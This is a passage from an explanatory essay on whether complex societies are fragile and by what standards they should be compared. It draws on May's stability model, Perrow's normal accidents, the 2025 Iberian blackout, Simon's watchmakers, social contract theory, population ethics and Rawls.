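Real economies have more protection than this model includes. Firms hold stocks, redesign products and find new suppliers, and their supply chains are finite. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues (2021) studied Japan's 2011 earthquake and tsunami and found that the disruption spread to the suppliers and customers of damaged firms, and to their suppliers and customers in turn. The loss was serious but far from a collapse, as they estimate that the disruption reduced Japan's economic growth over the following year by about half a percentage point.

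### Does size make a system unstable?

The ecologist Robert May (1972) asked whether systems in general become less stable as they gain parts and connections. Many ecologists believed that variety made nature steadier. May imagined a system whose parts would each recover from a small disturbance if left alone, and then connected them at random, so that some connections amplified a disturbance and others reduced it. A large system of this kind almost certainly recovers if:

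σ√(SC) < 1

Small disturbances almost certainly grow if σ√(SC) is above 1, where S is the number of parts, C (the connectance) is the share of possible connections that exist, and σ is the typical strength of a connection relative to how fast a part recovers on its own.

If σ = 0.2 and C = 0.1, the result for a system with 100 parts is 0.2 × √10, or 0.63, so the system is stable. With 1,000 parts it is 0.2 × √100, or 2, so the system is unstable. But the larger system also has about 100 connections per part instead of 10. If each part still had only 10, the result would be 0.63 again. In May's model, then, adding parts can make the system unstable only if it gives each part more connections or stronger ones.

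Real networks aren't random, and their structure can change the limit. Stefano Allesina and Si Tang (2012) examined systems in which one member of each interacting pair benefits at the other's expense, as foxes do when they eat hares. These systems stay stable up to a result of about 2.75, so the 1,000-part system with a result of 2 would recover if its parts interacted this way. Markets often work similarly. When bakers buy more flour, its price rises, so they then buy less.

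Other structures lower the limit. It falls to about 0.61 if the two members of every pair either help each other or harm each other, and even the 100-part system becomes unstable. For example, a bank that has to sell assets quickly lowers their price and may force other banks to sell. But May's condition covers only small disturbances and fixed rules, and a government can change the rules by closing the banks for a week. The condition is therefore useful for deciding what to look for in a society, but not for determining whether a particular one is stable.

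### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in technologies whose parts interact in ways nobody expects and are tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next with little slack in between. Small faults can then combine before anyone understands what is happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

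His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted.

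Andrew Hopkins (2001) objected that even this accident was avoidable. A valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio in 1977, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania. Researchers including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to have few accidents for such dangerous work. They credited constant training and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. Scott Sagan (1993) looked for similar reliability in the control of American nuclear weapons but found a worrying number of near misses, which supported Perrow's argument.

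Flying is the best evidence that people can make a complex technology safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–2022. But investigators have had thousands of crashes to learn from, and they cannot learn this way about failures that are very rare or happen for the first time.

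### The Iberian blackout

Spain and Portugal had such a failure on 28 April 2025, when almost all of their mainland lost power at 12:33 p.m. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years, and the first there caused by excessively high voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) presents the findings of an official inquiry by 49 experts from grid operators and regulators.

Voltage tends to rise on lightly loaded power lines unless equipment absorbs reactive power, energy that flows back and forth without doing useful work. The voltage in Spain began to vary significantly at 10:30 that morning. Power also started to oscillate across the network. Operators calmed the oscillations, but in doing so they reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage.

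Spain had devices called shunt reactors that could lower the voltage. Operators had switched some off while the voltage was low during the oscillations, and they had to switch them back on by hand. At 12:32, only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected.

The rest took less than half a minute. At 12:32:57, plants in Granada supplying 355 megawatts disconnected. Plants in Badajoz supplying another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16, and plants in five provinces supplying 928 megawatts disconnected a second later. Generators disconnect at high voltage to prevent damage, but these had also been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and caused more plants to disconnect. By 12:33:21, the power lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

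The automatic defences were no use against this kind of failure. They cut off customers to match falling supply, but lower demand tends to raise the voltage further.

Several arrangements had left the grid with little protection:

- Spain allowed voltages of up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, close to the level at which plants disconnect. Portugal's limit was 420.
- Many wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they did not absorb more when the voltage rose.
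- Some conventional power stations did not absorb as much as the rules required, and paid no penalty for this.
- Many generators had safety settings that broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid.

Perrow's theory fits much of this, because the faults interacted, nobody had time to respond, and devices that protected individual plants helped bring down the whole network. But Hopkins's objection fits too. Some companies had not followed existing rules, and the panel concluded that the remedies were already technically feasible.

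During the 2025 blackout, trains, traffic lights, cash machines and phone connections failed across the Iberian Peninsula, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2025). Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years and estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. Most were among women aged 85 and over. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) put the figure at 147, but could not rule out zero.

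Deaths did not clearly increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The weather was also mild. After a blackout in New York in August 2003, deaths from causes other than accidents rose by about 25 per cent, compared with a rise of 2.4 per cent in all deaths in Spain.

Power returned to parts of northern Spain and Andalusia by about 5 p.m. Portugal had full power in the early hours of the next day, and Spain had recovered about 99 per cent of demand by 7 a.m. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* notes that hydroelectric plants and the links to France and Morocco helped to restart the grid. Those links had disconnected during the failure, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance apart from a small part of south-west France. So the links were most useful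 because they could disconnect quickly and reconnect later.

Spain may have been lucky that the restart worked so well. Its competition regulator has warned that nobody has ever fully tested the process (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). The inquiry recommended testing every three years whether power stations can start without outside electricity, Digital Substation reports. It did not decide who was liable, and companies are still disputing that. In November 2026 the oil company Repsol sued Spanish power firms for €120 million (Euronews, 2026, *Repsol sues Spanish power firms for €120m over 2025 blackout*).

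### Two watchmakers

The economist Herbert Simon explained in "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) why it helps to build a system from semi-independent parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. If someone interrupts Tempus, his unfinished watch falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. If someone interrupts him, he loses only the unit he is working on.

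Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either man adds a piece. Tempus then has about a 1 in 23,000 chance (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of finishing any watch he starts. On average, he needs about 2.3 million steps to finish one watch, while Hora needs fewer than 1,200.

Simon thought most lasting complex systems resemble Hora's watches. Their parts interact strongly within each unit and weakly between units, so a disturbance in one unit takes time to affect the others. He noted that after Alexander the Great died, his empire split into some of the large units that had formed it, rather than into thousands of villages. A society built this way can lose a level of organisation and still have working parts, which would make Tainter's kind of collapse less disastrous.

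But independence costs money. Suppose 20 towns each have a power plant that fails 5 per cent of the time. If every town manages alone, they need 20 spare plants. If they share a grid, four spares are enough on all but about one day a year. Sharing saves the towns 16 plants, but one fault in the grid could now black out every town. They can keep most of the savings if they pay for switches that let a town separate from the grid, and for enough local generation to keep its hospital and water pumps running.

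Redundancy also has diminishing returns. In the factory with 100 inputs, a second supplier for each input raised the share of time the factory could run from 37 to 99 per cent. A third would raise it to 99.99 per cent, a gain of less than one percentage point for perhaps the same cost. That cost may be justified if the factory makes insulin, but probably not if it makes garden chairs.

Competition discourages even worthwhile precautions. A firm that keeps spare machines and a month's stock has higher costs every year than rivals that don't, and may go out of business before the crisis it prepared for arrives. Governments can require reserves, as they do of banks, but then customers or taxpayers pay for them.

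Households can keep reserves too. A month before the blackout, the European Commission advised people to store three days of supplies. Most families can afford some water, tinned food and a battery radio. But a family that runs out of money before each payday can't, and someone who needs an electric breathing machine may not be able to afford a backup battery that lasts the night.

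## By what standard should whole societies be compared?

People who accept the same facts about two societies can still disagree about which is better, because some judge by the average household and others by the worst off. Suppose most families in a society can get through a blackout safely but the poorest cannot. Someone who looks at the average household may consider that society well protected, while someone who looks at a poor family that relies on a breathing machine may not.

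### Must everyone gain?

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government strong enough to keep the peace would live in constant fear of violent death. Later philosophers developed his argument into a general defence of the state, known as social contract theory. Hardly anyone has agreed to such a contract, so most versions claim only that any reasonable person would, because everyone benefits.

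The theory has to justify the state to each person under it, and a homeless woman has no reason to accept a bargain that benefits only her neighbours. The theory therefore relies on the Lockean proviso, named after John Locke, who used a similar principle to defend private property. Widerquist and McCall (2021), in *The State of Nature, Prehistory, and Mythmaking*, interpret the proviso as a rule that rulers may impose an institution only if everyone under it is at least as well off as they could reasonably expect to be without it. The theory also needs the Hobbesian hypothesis, the factual claim that states meet this standard because everyone is better off under a state than they would be in a stateless society.

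Locke thought this was obvious. He wrote that a king in America had worse food, lodging and clothes than a day-labourer in England. Thomas Paine accepted the principle but thought that the poor of Europe lived worse than Native Americans did. Widerquist and McCall (2015), in *Myths about the State of Nature and the Reality of Stateless Societies*, set out to test the claim with evidence from anthropology. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

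1. Social contract theory justifies a state only if nobody under it could reasonably expect a better life in a stateless society.
2. Members of some stateless societies have plenty of company, usually get enough to eat, and answer to no boss or landlord.
3. Some people in today's states, such as the homeless and the destitute, live worse than that.
4. Social contract theory therefore does not justify today's states.

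"Everyone" here means a typical member of the most disadvantaged group, not the unluckiest person. The third premise was clearly true of some large groups in the past. In 1900, non-white males in the United States had a life expectancy of 32.5 years, about four and a half years less than the Ache had when they lived in the forest.

The premise is harder to establish today. Widerquist and McCall say that a forager who reached 15 could expect to live into her seventies, but in Gurven and Kaplan's data such people died at about 53 on average. Even in Niger, a newborn is now much more likely to reach adulthood than a forager's child was. The premise is most plausible for adults who survived childhood but now have no home, few friends and little hope of either. The anthropologist Kim Hill, who has spent more than 30 years with foragers and often stresses their hardships, told Widerquist and McCall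 that he didn't think everyone today was better off than foragers. Foragers seemed to him to suffer less depression and alienation, though he had also heard children in a forager camp crying from hunger.

The result depends partly on which stateless society we choose. Broadstreet's *The Hobbesian Hypothesis* notes that the evidence covers both forager bands and self-governing villages, and that violence varies greatly among them. Hobbes claimed that life without a state is always a state of war, so one peaceful people, such as the Batek of Malaysia, is enough to refute him. But to judge what a homeless man could reasonably expect without a state, we should look at typical stateless societies, not the most peaceful one. Dividing societies into those with and without states is also crude, and *Socio Economic Inequality in the Pleistocene and the Present* explains that it uses this division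 only because its opponents do. A stateless farming village can be much more complex than a band, so comparing societies with and without states only roughly compares more complex societies with less complex ones.

The baseline matters even more. Almost any state is better than what would follow if every government disappeared tomorrow, since 8 billion people could not live by foraging and many would face war and famine. Widerquist and McCall reply that states helped create this large population, so they can't fairly use it as an excuse for treating the poor badly. This baseline would also oddly imply that the first state in Mesopotamia, with stateless land all around it, owed its poor a better life than the United States owes its poor today.

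Asking how well off people would be without states raises a further problem, because most people alive today would never have been born if their ancestors had remained foragers. The proviso therefore makes sense only as a comparison between positions in society, such as a homeless adult's and an adult forager's.

The proviso also favours whichever society came first. Suppose 100 foragers form a state, which makes 99 of them better off and one worse off. The proviso forbids this change, but once the state exists, it also forbids going back, because 99 people would lose. Contract theorists can answer that imposing authority needs a justification and leaving people alone does not. This is a reason to doubt the state's right to obedience, but it doesn't tell us which society is better. As Widerquist and McCall point out, rejecting the Hobbesian hypothesis does not mean that the average person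 is worse off under a state.

Some people blame the plight of the poor mainly on neglect, and want states to help them rather than dissolve. If a country could easily house its homeless but chooses not to, that choice keeps them on the street, rather than complexity. Finland cut homelessness by more than half between 2008 and 2022, largely by giving people permanent homes, although the number rose again in 2024. This required complex institutions, including housing agencies, social workers and taxes. Still, people have lived in misery under states for some 5,000 years. A harm that is avoidable in principle but keeps recurring should count as one of the risks of complexity.

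### Average and total welfare

Before farming, the world probably held only a few million people. It now holds more than 8 billion, partly because farming supports more births and modern medicine prevents many deaths. Suppose a world of small-scale societies has 8 million people with an average welfare of 7, and a complex world has 8 billion with an average of 6. The table shows the total welfare in each world, depending on which score marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

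| Neutral score | Total in the small-scale world | Total in the complex world |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 million | 48 billion |
| 5 | 16 million | 8 billion |
| 6.5 | 4 million | −4 billion |

The small-scale world has the higher average, but the complex world has a far higher total unless a neutral life scores above 6, in which case its people would have been better off never living. Life satisfaction surveys don't settle this, because nobody knows which score corresponds to a neutral life.

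These averages cover only people alive at one time. If people live for 31 years in the small-scale world, like the foragers in Gurven and Kaplan's sample, and for 73 in the complex world, an average life contains 7 × 31 = 217 units of welfare in the first and 6 × 73 = 438 in the second. Averaging over whole lives therefore favours the complex world, even though its people are less happy on any given day.

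The total also depends on how long each world lasts. If the small-scale world survived for 200,000 years, the complex world would produce as much welfare in about 233 years. But if the complex world destroyed itself before then, its total would be lower.

Both rules have implications that most people find hard to accept. Under the average rule, one person with a welfare of 8 is better than 8 billion people at 7. The rule also implies that, in a world where everyone suffers terribly, it would be better to create another person who suffers slightly less, because that raises the average.

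The total rule leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the Repugnant Conclusion. With a neutral score of 0, 500 billion people at 0.1 have a total of 50 billion, slightly more than 8 billion people at 6. By this rule, the larger population is better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Some philosophers accept this conclusion. In 2021, 29 researchers argued that a theory of population ethics need not avoid it, because every known theory has some unwelcome implication.

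Another response is to count only benefits to people who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, saving a child from malaria is a great good, but causing more children to be born, as a complex society does, is not. This explains why many people admire modern medicine without thinking every country should have as many inhabitants as possible. It is little help in judging the change from foraging to farming, though, because that change affected who was born.

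### Priority for the worst off

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that inequalities in income and power are just only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. He meant this as a rule for arranging one society, but we can also use it to compare several. Prioritarianism, a more moderate view, gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off without ignoring everyone else. One way to do this is to add up the square roots of people's welfare, so that a rise from 1 to 4 counts as much as a rise from 4 to 9.

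The next table applies these rules to three societies of two people each.

| Welfare of the two people | Total | Sum of square roots | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.47 | 5 |
| 4 and 9 | 13 | 5.00 | 4 |
| 1 and 10 | 11 | 4.16 | 1 |

Every rule except Rawls's ranks an outcome where one person has 4 and the other has 9 above equality. But if the poorer person has only 1, giving extra weight to the badly off makes equality better, even though its total is still lower. A complex society can therefore be better than an equal band if its poorest members are nearly as well off as the band's members, but not if they are destitute.

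Judging societies only by their lowest position can give absurd results, because we would have to reject an enormous gain for millions of people if it made the worst-off person even slightly worse off. If we apply this standard to individuals, it also fails to distinguish between societies, because the worst-off person in almost any society is a baby who dies in pain. A society where half of children die would therefore rank no lower than one where 1 per cent do.

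Widerquist and McCall note that neither Rawls's theory nor utilitarianism, which aims to maximise welfare, depends on the Hobbesian hypothesis. Both theories compare a society with every possible arrangement, not just with statelessness, so they set a higher standard for rich countries than the Lockean proviso does. A country whose poorest people live slightly better than foragers satisfies the proviso, but it fails Rawls's test if it could easily do more for them.

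### What people choose

We could compare societies by looking at where people go when they have a choice, instead of assigning numbers to their lives. In the 1753 *Letter from Benjamin Franklin to Peter Collinson*, Franklin claimed that colonists whom Native Americans had captured young soon escaped "again into the Woods", even after their families had ransomed them and treated them kindly. He wrote that Native children brought up by colonists also went back to their own people, so he concluded that the simpler life attracted people in general.

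Vaughan and Richter, in *Crossing the Cultural Divide*, checked such claims against records of 1,641 New Englanders whom Native and French forces captured between 1675 and 1763. Only 24 certainly stayed with Native captors, and another 28 may have. Many of the others died or never had the choice, but the 24 were still only 6.2 per cent of those known to have spent the last part of their captivity with Native people. At least 202 captives stayed with the French in Canada, which was 44.8 per cent of those who spent the last part of their captivity with the French and outside prison. These records suggest that Franklin exaggerated, although the fate of 361 captives is unknown and the pattern may have been different in Pennsylvania, where he lived.

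He was right that age mattered. At least 38 of the 52 who stayed or may have stayed with Native captors were under 16 when captured. Native families often adopted captives to replace relatives who had died, so a child who refused to leave may have been choosing her new parents rather than a simpler society. The people least suited to life in the woods also never got to choose, because captors often killed infants, the old and the sick, who could not survive the journey.

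Vaughan and Richter conclude that more Native people probably joined New England's colonists than colonists joined Native societies, but many of these Native people had few alternatives. Englishmen kidnapped Squanto twice, and by the time he got home, disease had wiped out his people. He helped the Plymouth colonists to plant and fish, and lived among them until he died.

Movement out of states is easier to find. James C. Scott documented how people fled to the highlands of Southeast Asia for centuries to escape taxes, conscription and forced labour. Widerquist and McCall add the example of the Great Dismal Swamp, on the border of Virginia and North Carolina, where people lived beyond the government's reach for decades. They argue that most stateless areas disappeared because states conquered them, not because people stopped going there. This is good evidence that some people preferred to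 live without the states they knew. But many people in the swamp had escaped slavery, and running away from a slave-owner is not a rejection of towns, doctors or trade.

The philosopher George Klosko assumes that the great majority of people in modern societies would rather not live in the woods. Few move there today, but this may be partly because leaving is hard. Widerquist and McCall point out that states now claim nearly all the land and that few citizens have learned to live from it. Leaving also means losing one's family and friends. The philosopher Jean Hampton called such a choice "rigged", because the society has created the needs that make people choose it.

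Far more people move from villages to cities than from cities to villages. This suggests that cities offer something they want, but people also move because of drought, debt or war, and those who expect to do well are the most likely to go. Steven Stillman and colleagues (2015) avoided much of this problem by comparing Tongans who won a visa lottery to move to New Zealand with applicants who lost. The winners had much higher incomes and better mental health, but they were less happy. Tonga is a state with schools and hospitals, so the study is about moving to a richer and more complex society, not about leaving a hunter-gatherer band.

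People may also stay where they are because they don't know they would be better off elsewhere or can't afford to find out. Gharad Bryan and colleagues (2014) offered poor villagers in Bangladesh about $8.50, roughly the cost of a bus ticket, to look for work elsewhere during the hungry season. The offer led 22 per cent of households to send someone. Those households ate better, and many sent someone again the next year without another payment. But a much larger version of the programme in 2017 did not increase migration.

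Foragers often want some of what complex societies produce without wanting to join them. Charles Darwin complained that people in Tierra del Fuego never stopped asking for his belongings, even the buttons on his coat. Widerquist and McCall explain that in many bands, anyone who has something to spare must give it when asked, so the Fuegians may have been applying their own rules to him rather than envying his way of life. Starting in the 1970s, many Aboriginal Australians left larger settlements for small communities on their ancestral land, and took vehicles and radios with them.

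In 1984, nine Pintupi people who had lived as foragers in the Australian desert joined relatives in a settlement. One later returned to the desert, but the others stayed. They had seen both ways of life, so their decisions are more informative than most. But nearly all their relatives had already left the desert, so going back would have meant living almost alone.

Even a free and informed choice may reflect an adaptive preference. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The economist Amartya Sen found an example in a health survey from Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said their health was poor or indifferent, compared with only 2.5 per cent of widows, though widows were a notoriously deprived group. Sen concluded that the widows had learned to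 expect very little.

This idea applies to people in complex societies as well as simple ones. An office worker who can't imagine life without hot showers has adapted too. Widerquist and McCall warn that colonial governments often dismissed people's resistance as ignorance of their own good. A fairer test is whether people keep their preference after trying the alternative and having a real chance to go back, though very few people have ever been in that position.

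### Is complexity valuable in itself?

Some philosophers think a society can be valuable for reasons other than how well its members live. Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, argue that organised complexity is good in itself, whether in a rainforest, a symphony or a society. They want people to preserve it, increase it and support whatever helps them do this, such as libraries.

They measure it by the computer scientist Charles Bennett's concept of "logical depth". An object's logical depth is the time the shortest program that produces its description takes to run. A million zeros have little depth because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits also have little depth, because the shortest program contains them and copies them out. The first million digits of π are deep, because a short program can produce them only after a long calculation. By this measure, padding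 a form with pointless questions doesn't necessarily make it deeper.

This theory would not always favour large modern societies. Under one of the rules Vidal and Delahaye consider, a second copy of an object adds almost no value. A thousandth similar suburb would then add little, while the disappearance of a small foraging people's language and knowledge could be a serious loss.

But the theory has trouble explaining why people matter equally. Vidal and Delahaye admit that, strictly applied, it would seem to value a genius above an average person. They suggest equal rights because these best fit democracy and social efficiency, but logical depth itself gives no reason for equality. No general method can calculate logical depth exactly, so in practice people would have to approximate it. The most serious objection is that suffering can be highly organised. An empire with an intricate system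 of slave labour might have more depth than a happy village, but that is no reason to prefer the empire.

Perfectionists value human excellence rather than complexity itself. A band of 20 people could never produce modern physics, great novels or orchestral music, and perfectionists can argue that these achievements justify some loss of comfort or equality. This is plausible if the losses are small. But Rawls pointed out that putting excellence above everything could have justified slavery in ancient Greece, if Greek philosophy and art depended on it.

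Small-scale societies also have their own forms of excellence. The anthropologist Harold Conklin found in the 1950s that the Hanunóo, who farm forest clearings in the Philippines, distinguished more than 1,600 kinds of plant. Among the Aka of Central Africa, whole communities sing complicated music in several parts. A complex society may produce greater works, but most of its members only listen to them. A perfectionist therefore has to decide whether the greatest achievements matter more than how many people develop their own abilities.

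### When standards conflict

A person can have more autonomy than someone else but lower welfare. A woman whose parents chose her husband and her work may be content, while her sister who left for the city may be lonely but glad that she made her own choices. People who value autonomy only because it usually makes life go better may think the first sister is better off. Those who value it for its own sake may disagree, even if both sisters describe their lives honestly.

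The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, are a harder case because they can't make an informed decision about modern medicine without the contact they have refused. They drive outsiders away, and India forbids visits. Leaving them alone respects their choice and avoids the risk of bringing diseases like those that killed about 40 per cent of the Ache, but some of them, including children, may die of illnesses that a nurse could treat.

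Some lives may be impossible to rank, and Joseph Raz proposed a test for this. Suppose neither a good life as a forager nor a good life as a surgeon seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, adding an extra day of holiday to the surgeon's life would make it better. Most people would still be unsure, so the two lives are probably not equal, and Raz concluded that they are incomparable. Another explanation is that one life is slightly better and we can't tell which.

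Whole societies are even harder to rank, but some comparisons remain possible. Imagine scoring three societies from 0 to 10:

| Society | Welfare | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful band | 5 | 8 |
| Well-governed state | 8 | 5 |
| Oppressive state | 4 | 4 |

The well-governed state scores higher than the band only if welfare counts for more than half of the score. Someone who cares more about freedom can reasonably prefer the band. But the oppressive state is worse than the other two on both measures, so it ranks last whatever weight we give each.
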